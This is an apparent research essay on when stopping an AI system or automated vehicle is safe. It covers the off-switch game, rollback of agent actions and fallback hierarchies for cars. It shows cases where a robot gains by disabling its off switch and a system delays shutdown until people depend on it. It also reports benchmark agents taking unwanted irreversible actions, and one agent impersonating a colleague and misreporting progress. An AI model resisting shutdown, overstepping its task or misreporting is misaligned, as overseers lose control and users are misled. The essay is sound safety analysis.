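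The reply is still somewhat persuasive for machines like the cleaning robot, which is safe when it stands still. With an inaction baseline, designers of such machines don't have to list everything they care about, and an agent penalized for every deviation from the baseline will err towards a state that was acceptable to begin with. Lindner and colleagues also name a cleaning robot as a case in which inaction is a safe policy. But designers still need to know that inaction is safe before they choose it as the baseline, and they can't learn this from the penalty.

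### Choosing a different baseline

The most direct fix is to compare the agent with a policy that designers already know to be safe, such as the competent driver in the table. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better form of inaction for a car, but they note that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. Lindner and colleagues say that experts could design a safe policy, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

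A safe policy is harder to specify than a null action because it requires knowledge of the task. To predict what a competent driver would do, the agent needs to know where the road goes and how the car responds to the wheel. It would lose much of this knowledge if its model of the car failed. The safe policy also has to replace the null action in the rollouts. Otherwise the agent would compare two rollouts in which one careful step is followed by a crash. Lindner and colleagues make the same criticism using the example of an agent that jumps. In a rollout of null actions, it can take off but can't prepare its landing. They suggest continuing each rollout with the agent's current policy instead.

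Another fix is to judge a whole plan rather than one action. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes it. If the penalty counts every difference from inaction, the agent is penalized again for closing the door, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing at that point. Naiff and Goel suggest letting the agent choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and comparing the result with that of doing nothing for the same period. Opening and then closing the door would then incur little penalty.

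This allows some harmful offsetting within the period and misses effects after it ends, but Naiff and Goel consider short-term offsetting less dangerous than undoing old changes that other people have come to rely on. It does not help in the bend, where doing nothing for the whole period is worse than doing nothing for one step.

Designers can also make asking a person the baseline, or have the penalty prompt the agent to ask. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could be a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of something the agent weighs alone. Asking suits a plan that the agent can delay, but the car in the bend would probably leave the road before anybody answered.

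Researchers can also define the baseline without reference to the agent's actions. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the baseline at the value people get if nobody deploys the agent, and call performance below it detrimental. They measure how detrimental it is against a second, usually much lower value, which people get in a world that unfolds independently of what they want. If the baseline is 100 and the second value is 0, an agent that brings the value down to 40 has destroyed 60% of what people would have had without it.

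Marklund and colleagues give their baseline its own rule for how the world changes without the agent, separate from the effects of any action the agent can take. The baseline for the automated driver in the bend is therefore not a crash. If nobody had deployed it, a person would have been driving, and the baseline value would reflect an ordinary trip. But the baseline is a standard for judging an agent, not an instruction for it. Switching the driver off mid-bend doesn't bring about the baseline, because it doesn't put a person at the wheel. The designers also have to estimate what people would have done without the agent, which Marklund and colleagues treat as uncertain by averaging over the possibilities.

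### Giving the off switch a value of zero

Doing nothing also has a value of zero in a well-known argument about whether a robot would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot has three options when considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which they assign a value of 0 "without loss of generality". Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

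Suppose the robot thinks *U* is equally likely to be 10 or −4. Acting at once is worth 3 on average. If the robot asks first, a rational human allows the action when *U* is 10 and switches the robot off when *U* is −4, so asking is worth half of 10, or 5. The robot therefore gains 2 by leaving its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either above or below zero.

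The result depends on the human choosing well. In their example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool, showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They model imperfect people as making more mistakes when less is at stake. A parameter sets how often people err, and it is 0 for a perfectly rational person. When it is 5, asking the human is worth about 3.8 in the numerical example, still more than acting at once. When it is 10, asking is worth only about 2.9, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

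Setting the value of switching off to 0 doesn't change the mathematics. If its actual value is −20, adding 20 to every outcome gives an equivalent game in which it is 0. But *U* then measures how much better the action is than switching the robot off, so a positive *U* no longer means that the action does people any good. The table keeps the values of the two possible actions at 10 and −4 and changes only the value of switching off.

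| Value of being switched off | Act at once | Ask a person who knows this value | Ask a person who believes it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| −2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| −20 | 3 | 3 | −5 |

If switching off has a value of −2, it does some harm, but less than the bad action does, so the switch is still worth having. If the value is −20, as for a car that would crash if switched off in a bend, a person who knows this allows both actions, and the robot gains nothing by asking before it acts. The theorem still holds, because the gain is zero and not negative, but the robot no longer has a reason to preserve its switch.

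The last column is more worrying. A person who believes that stopping is harmless presses the switch whenever the action is bad, and half the time this causes a harm of 20 to prevent a harm of 4. A robot that knows stopping can cause harm would serve this person best by disabling the switch, for the same reason that the car should not give a toddler a switch. But a robot that falsely believes stopping is worth −20 has the same reason to disable the switch, even when the person would have used it correctly.

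The game also assumes that an action the human allows after a wait has the same value as if the robot had taken it at once. This is reasonable for a robot about to paint a fence, but for the car in the bend, waiting has the same result as the null action unless something keeps steering in the meantime.

The value of being switched off can also change over time. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) examines giving a powerful AI system the goal of shutting itself down, as a safeguard in case it is more capable than its makers expected. One of his concerns is that the system may fail to shut down for a long time, help with many things until people depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then find a way to shut down. A shutdown on the day the makers first turned the system on would have done them very little harm. To know how much harm it would do years later, they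 would need to track who relies on the system and what those people could use instead.

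## Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

Shutting down an AI system can do harm even if nobody relies on it, because it may be halfway through a task. This is often true of AI agents, which are language models that use tools. A program called a harness gives the model a task, and the model outputs a request for a tool, such as a database query or a booking service. The harness runs the tool and gives the model the result. These steps repeat until the model produces a final answer.

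An AI agent stops as soon as the harness stops calling the model. It has no momentum, unlike a car or an aircraft, and it can't fall over. The danger is that stopping may leave whatever the agent has already acted on in an unsafe state.

### A transfer halted halfway

Suppose an agent has to pay £100 in rent for a tenant. The tenant's account, in one ledger, holds £500, and the landlord's, in another, holds £200. The agent first debits the tenant and then credits the landlord.

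| What the agent does | Tenant | Landlord | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never starts | £500 | £200 | £700 |
| Halts after the debit | £400 | £200 | £600 |
| Finishes | £400 | £300 | £700 |

If the agent never starts, the rent may be late, but the tenant still has the money and can pay another way. If it halts after the debit but before the landlord receives the money, the tenant has lost £100 and still owes the rent, and whoever keeps the books has to look for the missing £100. Halting partway is worse than either finishing or never starting.

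The next agent to pick up the task sees £400 in one account and £200 in the other. At least three histories could have led to these balances:

- The tenant had £400 all along and nobody has started the transfer, so the agent should debit and credit.
- The previous agent halted after the debit, so the agent should only credit.
- The previous agent did both, but the credit is still on its way, so the agent should do nothing.

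If the agent starts again when the debit has already gone through, it takes a second £100 from the tenant. If it credits the landlord while the first credit is still on its way, it pays the rent twice. There are three possible worlds, each with a different right action, so the result for the robot in the doorway applies. An agent that can see only the balances has a worst-case chance of a mistake of at least two-thirds.

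A log helps. The first agent could write down "transfer 17, £100 from tenant to landlord" before it starts, and tick off each step as it finishes. But if it halts between debiting the tenant and ticking off the debit, the log will wrongly show the debit as not done. The debit and the tick have to form an atomic step, meaning that everybody else sees either both or neither.

If both accounts are in the same database, the transfer can be atomic. The database prepares both changes and then writes a single commit record. When it restarts after a crash, it keeps the changes that have a commit record and discards the others. The agent can halt at any moment, and the balances will be either £500 and £200 or £400 and £300. Stopping is as safe here as it is for the cleaning robot on a level floor, because the database's designers already worked out what should happen to unfinished changes.

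### When neither ledger can decide alone

Separate ledgers have no shared commit record. Databases can still agree on a transfer by using two-phase commit, a protocol run by a coordinator, which could be the agent's harness:

1. The coordinator asks both ledgers to prepare. Each one saves enough information to make its change or discard it later, locks the account against other changes, and votes yes. A ledger that can't do this votes no.
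2. If both vote yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and sends it to them. Otherwise it sends a decision to abort. Each ledger carries out the decision and releases its lock.

A ledger can abort on its own until it votes, because the coordinator can't commit without its vote. Once it votes yes, it must commit if the coordinator decides to commit, and it is "in doubt" until the decision arrives.

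Suppose the harness halts after both ledgers have voted yes. The tenant's ledger has no record of whether the landlord's ledger has already received a decision. If it commits and the other has aborted, £100 disappears, and if it aborts and the other has committed, the landlord receives £100 that nobody paid. Unlike the robot in the doorway, the ledger can safely wait, but the account stays locked while it does, so the tenant can't buy food with the other £400. For a company that makes 40 payments an hour, a three-hour outage would hold up 120 payments.

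The ledgers can sometimes resolve this by exchanging messages. If the landlord's ledger has received the decision, it can forward it to the other ledger, and if it hasn't voted yet, both can safely abort. But if both have voted yes and neither has received the decision, they have to wait for the coordinator. Of the five premises behind a stop, this wait depends most on the last, that things stay safe until help arrives.

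Two databases on a good network can finish the protocol in a fraction of a second. An agent may take a minute to choose its next call, or wait overnight for a person's approval, which is too long to keep accounts locked. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long-lasting transactions can cause severe slowdowns or force a chain of other transactions to roll back. Agents also use services, such as email, that cannot prepare an action and then wait for a decision.

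### Repeating a step safely

If designers can't make the whole task atomic, they can at least make each step safe to repeat. An agent that repeats "subtract £100" takes the money twice. "Set the balance to £400" has the same effect however often the agent sends it, but it would erase any deposit that arrived in the meantime. It is better to give each transfer a unique number, so that a ledger that has already processed transfer 17 ignores a second request with that number.

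An agent that resumes after a halt often doesn't know whether its last request succeeded. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that a missing reply doesn't prove that a request failed, because the service may have acted before the reply was lost. In LIMBO, one of two 2026 benchmarks they cite, leading models duplicated a write that was still under way, or that had been delivered again, in 56% to 74% of episodes. Putting a unique number on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, the other benchmark, simply retrying after a lost acknowledgment duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. These rates apply when a write is already in doubt, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate writes in ordinary use.

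Unique numbers are harder to use with agents than with ordinary software, because the model writes its request from scratch each time. If the harness computes the number from the wording, "March rent for Ms Chen" and "Rent, Chen, March" get different numbers and the ledger accepts both. To avoid this, the harness would have to assign the number to the task before the model writes anything.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's state from which it can resume, can cause the same problem. If the harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no memory of paying and may pay again. Restoring the agent's memory without undoing its actions can therefore be worse than doing neither. Wang and colleagues describe a security analysis of checkpoints in five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payments, unauthorised forwarding of mail and a way around a malware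 check.

### Undoing what the agent has done

Some tasks can't be atomic but shouldn't be left half done. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short atomic ones, each with a compensating action that can offset it later. For the debit, the compensating action is to pay £100 back to the tenant. Nobody has to hold a lock between the steps, but others can see the unfinished state, so the tenant's card may be declined before the money is returned.

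Perera and colleagues adapt this idea to agents. Their example is an agent that books a flight and a hotel for a trip but can't get a car, so the customer has paid for a trip that can't go ahead. Their system, RAC, runs alongside the agent and works as follows:

1. It logs every tool call with its inputs and results.
2. If a call fails, it retries when the error looks temporary. Otherwise it asks a language model to find another tool.
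3. If that also fails, it works backwards through the log and runs a compensating action for each call, here cancelling the hotel and then the flight.
4. It adds an account of what it has undone to the agent's context, so the agent doesn't continue as if the flight still existed.

To cancel the flight, RAC needs two pieces of information: that "cancel flight" offsets "book flight", and that the confirmation number from the booking must be passed on. The agent's developer or the tool's maker can supply them. If neither has, RAC uses a language model to infer them.

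In the paper's hardest test, an agent books flights for three people, but the third booking is bound to fail, and the agent should then cancel the other two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, a rival system that plans everything in advance succeeded in one, and an ordinary agent succeeded in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but RAC's failures are a reason for caution because its recovery is not supposed to depend on the model's reasoning. By default in these experiments, a language model still had to find the compensating actions.

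Another test used customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. A run counted as a success if the agent either completed the task or declined it without leaving side effects. The rival system scored 100% and RAC scored 99%, but the rival completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. The success score does not show this difference, just as a collision count does not show whether a robot ever moved.

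If RAC finds no compensating action for a call, it treats the call as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification, because an error message would get in the way of harmless operations that have no opposite, such as printing text. But sending an email has no opposite either. As Wang and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent". If the agent has emailed the trip dates to the customer's employer, RAC cancels the bookings but does nothing about the email. A second email can correct the first, but only if somebody realises that it needs correcting, and the employer may already have arranged a meeting around the trip.

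Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, make the opposite choice. Their system rejects a call to a remote service beforehand if it cannot undo the call. For everything else, it creates "statepoints", which are restorable versions of everything the agent can change, both on its own machine and elsewhere. If an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes, for example, restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the changes in the database.

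On the agent's own machine, Planarian freezes the running programs and saves the files and memory that have changed since the last statepoint. It can't copy somebody else's server, so it replaces each request to a remote database with three statements, run as one atomic transaction, that save the old values, make the change and record which rows it affected. To return to a statepoint, Planarian undoes the remote changes in reverse order and restores the local copy. It waits for any running tool call to finish before taking a statepoint, so it never saves a half-finished call.

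Planarian adds little running time, partly because it can save its copies while the model is generating its next step. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs with and without it. On nine system-administration tasks, it added 1% to the total time, compared with 20% for a version that saved everything each time. On 16 tasks of building and configuring software, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%. On 50 database tasks, it added 3%, including the time to undo remote changes. In the game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier saved states scored 15 times as much as one that could not, though going back in a game doesn't require notifying anyone affected.

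The remote part of the prototype covers only SQL databases. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on. Suppose the agent debits the tenant £100, taking the balance from £500 to £400, and the tenant then pays in £50. If Planarian undoes the debit by restoring the old value, the balance returns to £500 and the £50 is lost. Adding back £100 would give the correct £550, but that requires knowing that the change was a payment and not, say, a corrected typing error.

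Undoing a task therefore takes a detailed model that covers which actions the agent took and in what order, what offsets each of them, and whether anybody has relied on them since. A compensating action can also fail. If the hotel refuses to cancel, RAC reports an error to the user, who is left with a half-cancelled trip.

Another approach is to hold back actions that nobody can undo. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon that puts outward effects in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. If the agent stops before the release, the harness can delete an unsent email. But this works only if the agent doesn't need a reply to that email to continue.

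### Why going back may not be enough

Even a perfect restoration helps only if it removes the cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read the complete records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, Claude followed a written protocol to record where the error entered, what carried it forward, and what could have caught it.

The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. An agent or check flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had led to the previous one.

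The study also estimates how often different controls would have both noticed the error and been able to act on it. An independent judge that reads evidence the agent has ignored would have done both in 74% of the runs, fixing the terms of the task at the start in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment in 43%. Checkpointing would have done both in only one run, probably because a checkpoint preserves an earlier state but doesn't detect errors.

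These results are useful for understanding mistaken beliefs but provide little evidence about undoing harm to others, because no action touched a shared or outside system in 92 of the runs. Nobody reran the agents with the proposed controls, and no people independently annotated the runs under the same protocol. People had earlier judged which mistake was decisive in 88 runs. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs, though Claude and the people were not looking for exactly the same thing.

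Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION*, try to prevent a restored agent from repeating its mistake. Their method saves a checkpoint before every action and makes three decisions:

- When to go back. A reviewing model examines the run whenever the agent asks to go back, and also at intervals that get shorter when the run looks doubtful.
- How far to go back. The method looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, to keep as much good work as possible.
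- What to remember. The agent keeps lessons about the environment and about failed attempts, but not claims about its current situation.

Suppose an agent in a game finds a key in a drawer, takes it and later gets stuck. If the agent rewinds the game to before it opened the drawer, it should still remember that the drawer contains a key, but not believe that it has the key.

This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible policy with their method is at least as good as the best policy with more limited forms of going back, because their method includes those forms as special cases. The proof doesn't show that the reviewing model will choose well. The method also needs an environment that the system can restore before every action, which excludes most tasks that involve other people's money or inboxes.

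### Whether agents stop when they should

A defender of stopping could reply that agents today do more harm by carrying on than by halting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should do one task in each pair. The other version differs in a single detail that gives the agent a reason not to do it, such as a missing tool, contradictory instructions or a document whose records disagree about its year. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always refuses.

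The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models did the task in 80.6% of cases where they should have, but held back in only 59.1% of cases where they should have. Liu and colleagues ran the tests by May 2026, so newer models may do better, but greater general ability does not clearly solve the problem. Some model families got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back from one generation to the next.

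In one task, the agent is told to cancel a flight and rebook, but the requirements for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. In another case, three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown it to the agent.

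Sixty-eight of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, too, contained evidence against the error before the end, and in 60 of these no agent acted on it. But they selected only failed runs, so their sample excludes any run in which an agent noticed such evidence and recovered. Liu and colleagues' figure for how often agents hold back is better evidence on this point, because they set the tasks without knowing how the agents would respond.

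AgentAbstain doesn't score the state an agent leaves behind. For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues check whether the agent made any critical tool calls, such as a payment or a cancellation, and have a language model judge its closing reply. In the version of a task where the agent should hold back, it passes only if it made none of these calls and clearly refused or asked for clarification. An agent that cancels a flight, notices the problem and restores the same booking therefore fails, even if the traveller loses nothing.

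The benchmark is therefore good evidence for checking before the first irreversible action, but not for halting after it. Once an agent has cancelled the flight, stopping leaves the traveller stranded. In 166 of the 263 pairs, before using any tool, the agent could see from the instructions or the tool list why it should hold back, so it could have refused without leaving anything half done.

### When the same doubt should lead to different choices

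How sure an agent needs to be before it stops depends on how far it has got. Return to the rent, and suppose the agent suspects that it has the wrong account number for the landlord. Let *q* be the probability that the number is wrong. Paying a stranger would do £100 of harm, and a correct payment would do none, so finishing has an expected cost of £100 × *q*. The other costs are assumptions too:

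| Choice | Cost | Better than finishing if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before starting | £1 for the delay | 1% |
| Return the debit, then ask | £2 | 2% |
| Halt after the debit | £30 for late fees and an investigation | 30% |

If the agent has a 10% doubt, it should ask before it starts. If it has already taken the money, it should give it back and then ask. If it can't give the money back, it should finish the payment, because finishing costs £10 on average, while leaving the transfer half done costs £30. The value of being switched off therefore changes from one step to the next, whereas in the off-switch game it was the same whenever it happened.

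A person who presses a stop button often doesn't know which step the agent is on. Suppose an agent is paying 200 suppliers, and each payment takes six seconds, including three seconds between the debit and the credit. Half of all halts at random moments would then leave a payment unfinished. The harness could avoid this by waiting up to three seconds for the current payment to finish, much as the humanoid robot Digit keeps its motors powered until it can stop without falling.

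But letting the agent finish its current step is a bad idea if the agent itself is the danger. If somebody has hijacked it with malicious instructions, the current payment may be the theft, and the harness should cut the agent off immediately. A separate program can then complete or reverse the unfinished payment. Having such a program makes an immediate halt much easier to justify, but it needs a log that the agent couldn't alter. Designers can also arrange a task so that it has few dangerous stopping points.

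### Halts that nobody hears about

An agent can also do harm by not acting when somebody is relying on it to act. In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs in which agents should have held back, they made no critical call but didn't say that they had refused. Liu and colleagues count this as a harmless failure, since the agent changed nothing. In real use, however, a traveller who has asked for an earlier flight and hears nothing may go to the airport at the wrong time.

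Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner" instead of looking for him or her. It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes. Waiting caused no new damage, but it left the account renamed and the code uncopied, while the agent's reports suggested that an answer was on its way.

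The software around an agent can also hide the fact that the agent has stopped. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those 26, the software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Human labellers had earlier blamed a different agent for the failure in 21 of those 25. This finding is more reliable than the study's judgements about errors because it comes from a simple text search.

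In those 25 runs, stopping led to a made-up answer that a user could mistake for a finished task, rather than to silence or a request for help. Blocking the request may have been justified, but the harness needed to report that the run had ended early. For the rent, a useful message would be "transfer 17: tenant debited, landlord not credited, credit not sent". With that message, the next agent can finish the payment with a single call instead of having to guess from the two balances.

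## Choosing and building a fallback

An agent that has already debited a tenant's account may do less harm by finishing the payment than by halting. Similarly, a car with a failing part may be safer driving slowly to the shoulder than stopping in its lane. In both cases, the designer has to compare the danger of stopping now with the danger of continuing to a better stopping place.

### Stop here or carry on

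For the car, let the risk rate be the chance of a serious crash per minute. The car should stop where it is if

(risk rate while stopped here × waiting time) < (risk rate of degraded operation × time to refuge) + (risk rate at refuge × waiting time)

Degraded operation means driving with something broken or missing. The refuge is the better stopping place, and the waiting time is how long the car stands still before people take over.

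The following figures are invented. A car stopped in a live motorway lane faces a risk of 0.001 a minute, half the rate in the earlier example with 1,200 vehicles an hour. Help takes 20 minutes to arrive, so stopping there carries a total risk of 0.020, or 2%. The degraded car could instead drive for two minutes to a lay-by, at a risk of 0.004 a minute, and wait there for 20 minutes at 0.0001 a minute. That comes to 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010, or 1%, so the car should drive on, even though a minute of driving is four times as dangerous as a minute stopped in the lane. Driving on is the better choice as long as its risk is below 0.009 a minute.

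If help could arrive within about nine minutes, the car should stop in the lane instead of driving to the lay-by. If it has already waited 12 of the 20 minutes, staying for the other eight carries a risk of 0.008, while moving to the lay-by carries 0.0088, so it should now stay even though it should have driven on at first. A safer refuge isn't always worth driving to either. Driving six minutes to a car park carries a risk of 0.024, which is more than the risk of waiting the full 20 minutes in the lane.

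The formula also assumes that the car reaches the refuge. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine this decision for a remote operator, who can leave a stopped car where it is, return it to traffic or drive it slowly to a better place. They list several ways moving the car can make things worse. The operator's connection may drop partway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, and nearby drivers may not expect a car that has been stopped for some time to move. Suppose a car that fails on the way ends up in a place with a risk rate of 0.005 a minute, where 20 minutes of waiting carries a risk of 0.1. If the chance of failing on the way is above about one in 10, the car in the example should stay in its lane.

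A single rate per minute counts every serious crash the same, although some injure people far more badly than others. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, set separate limits for several levels of injury. They simulated a car that might hit a jaywalking pedestrian or, if it brakes, be struck by the vehicle behind. They report that using several levels made the car's driving safer. The rates must also cover harm to other people. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) simulates a faulty car in a string of automated cars and compares braking inside the lane with braking only after leaving it, because the choice affects every car behind.

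### Choosing when the rates are uncertain

These rates come from a model, which is a problem because the car needs a fallback when a model has failed. But some of the rates may still be sound after the failure. A broken camera gives the car no reason to revise its estimate of how often drivers run into stationary vehicles, but wheels slipping on ice do, because the drivers behind are on the same ice. The designer therefore has to ask which rates a particular failure puts in doubt.

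Ranges of risk can be enough to choose a fallback. Suppose designers know only that the risk rate for a car stopped in the lane is between 0.0005 and 0.002 a minute, so that stopping carries a risk of 0.010 to 0.040. If the rate for degraded driving is between 0.002 and 0.004 a minute, driving on carries a risk of 0.006 to 0.010. Within these ranges, driving on is never riskier than stopping. But if the car has lost its forward sensors, the upper limit for driving might be 0.05 a minute, and the risk of driving on could be as high as 0.102. The ranges now overlap, so they don't show which choice is safer. A cautious designer could compare the worst cases, 0.040 and 0.102, and have the car stop, but this choice still depends on the upper limits being right.

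Designers can also make the comparison in advance, using crash records and tests on cars without faults, and store one answer for each combination of fault and road. A car that loses its forward sensors on a motorway then looks up "stop in lane" without calculating anything. It still has to identify the fault and the road correctly, so the list needs an entry for faults the car doesn't recognise.

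The same applies to industrial plants. ARIA (2011), a French government database of industrial accidents, advises plants that keep running with equipment or staff missing to define a specific plan for doing so as safely as in normal operation. It also warns that this degraded operation can be the first phase of a serious accident. Without such a plan, staff have to estimate the risk rate of degraded operation while the plant is already running that way.

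Sometimes neither option is good enough. If the designers accept a risk of at most 0.005 per incident, stopping in the lane (0.020) and driving on to the lay-by (0.010) are both too risky. Kröger and Brettin recognise that a remote operator may face two unacceptable options. They suggest keeping the car off roads where stopping would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can drive there well.

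### Keeping a safe rest within reach

The general rule is to take an action only if the fallback could still bring the system to a safe rest afterwards. Bastani's shield applies this rule to a balancing cart, and Mitsch and colleagues apply it to a robot's distance from obstacles.

When choosing a route, the controller has to look further ahead than one braking distance. Suppose a tunnel is 3 km long and has no shoulder. At 20 m/s the car takes two and a half minutes to get through, and a fault inside would leave it stopped in the lane. If that is unacceptable, the car should take another road, which makes the trip longer.

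In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to cars with remote drivers. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site that its software can't handle, and a remote operator drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and the car's own software wasn't designed for the site. The car might hit a worker or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. Since nobody can guarantee a radio link well enough, Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can bring the car to an adequate stop by itself.

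This replaces a guarantee about the network with a requirement that engineers can test on the car. The drawback is that a remote driver can no longer help in some of the places where the car most needs it, unless the manufacturer builds an on-board fallback that can handle those places.

Checking whether a system can reach a resting state requires a model. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that shields that make this check need a representation of which states are safe. When the dynamics are random, certainty is usually impossible, so *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* simulates many runs of the backup with random disturbances. It fits a box around the simulated states at each time step, and lets the learned policy act only if the boxes stay within the safe region and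 end near a stable resting state. This requires knowing the distribution of the disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data, and also accepts states from which recovery is highly probable rather than certain.

A high probability that the fallback works may not be enough if the system uses it often. If a robot uses its fallback 50 times a day, with a one in 1,000 chance of failure each time, the fallback will fail about once every 20 days on average.

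### Reserving what the stop will need

A system can reach a resting state only if it has kept enough energy, time and control to get there. Suppose a drone has 30 minutes of charge and its operator wants it home with five minutes to spare. In still air, it can fly out for 12.5 minutes and return in the same time. If a tailwind carries it out at 10 m/s and it returns against the wind at 6 m/s, the return from that distance takes almost 21 minutes, and the battery runs out three minutes from home. In this wind, the drone has to turn round after about 9.4 minutes. An operator who plans for this wind every day gives up some range on calm days.

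If an AI agent is limited to 100 tool calls, and each booking takes one call to make and one to cancel, it should stop after 50 bookings so that it can still undo them all. Designers could avoid holding half of its calls in reserve by giving it a separate allowance that it can use only for clean-up.

In control engineering, authority is how much force a controller can still apply. Tyres use the same grip for cornering and braking. If the friction coefficient is 0.7 and a bend takes up 0.6 of it, the grip left for braking is

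√(0.7² − 0.6²) = 0.36

At first, the car can slow only about half as hard as on a straight road. If it takes the bend 18% more slowly, cornering needs only 0.4, which leaves 0.57 for braking.

Before an agent makes a booking, it should have permission to cancel it, and this permission has to last longer than the task. If the stop button revokes every permission at once, the agent can't cancel anything, so a separate clean-up program should keep permission to cancel bookings but not to make them.

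### Several fallbacks in order

A system that has lost its steering needs a different fallback from one that has lost a single camera. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) observes that the abilities a car must retain depend on the fault, because after some faults it has to keep driving in a reduced way and after others it only has to reach a stop. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that cars therefore need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions. Smith's essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes a similar ranking of stopping places, from the spot where the car already is, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the door of a hospital's emergency department.

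A simple hierarchy for a car might look like this:

| Fallback | What the car must be able to do | What must be true of the place |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly to a car park | Sense all round, steer, brake and find the way | There is a free space |
| Stop on the shoulder | Sense the shoulder and the traffic beside and behind, steer and brake | The shoulder is wide and empty |
| Stop in the lane | Sense the lane, steer and brake | Drivers behind notice the car in time |
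| Brake without steering | Brake | The road is straight enough, and drivers behind notice the car in time |

Further down the table, the car needs fewer abilities but depends more on the road and on other drivers. The last fallback doesn't have weaker assumptions than the others in the sense defined earlier, because in some worlds driving to the car park is safe and braking in the lane isn't. A sensible procedure is to rule out every fallback that relies on something the car has lost or that can no longer be trusted, and then use the stop-or-continue rule to choose among the rest.

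While the car tries one fallback, it must still be able to carry out the next one. If it spends ten seconds looking for a gap beside it while approaching a queue, it may no longer have room to stop in its own lane. Zhong and colleagues' robot stops first instead. This order suits a machine that is safe at rest, because stopping gives it time for everything else, but a car in a fast lane doesn't have that time.

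The last fallback should also share as little as possible with the system it replaces. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte et al., 2021) describes a separate Safe Halt function, which takes over if the normal driving function can no longer keep the car safe and brings it to a stopping condition selected beforehand. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a sensor and the guard that monitors it can fail from a common cause, for instance if both use the same data stream.

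Suppose a car has three fallbacks, each of which fails one time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if one fault in 50 disables the computer that runs all of them, they fail together at least that often. A fourth fallback on the same computer would hardly help. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry's finding that adding identical emergency generators isn't enough for extreme reliability, and that generators of different designs are needed. Different systems cost more to design, test and maintain, and some dependence always remains. For example, every fallback in the table needs brakes and some grip on the road.

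### Plans that can be aborted

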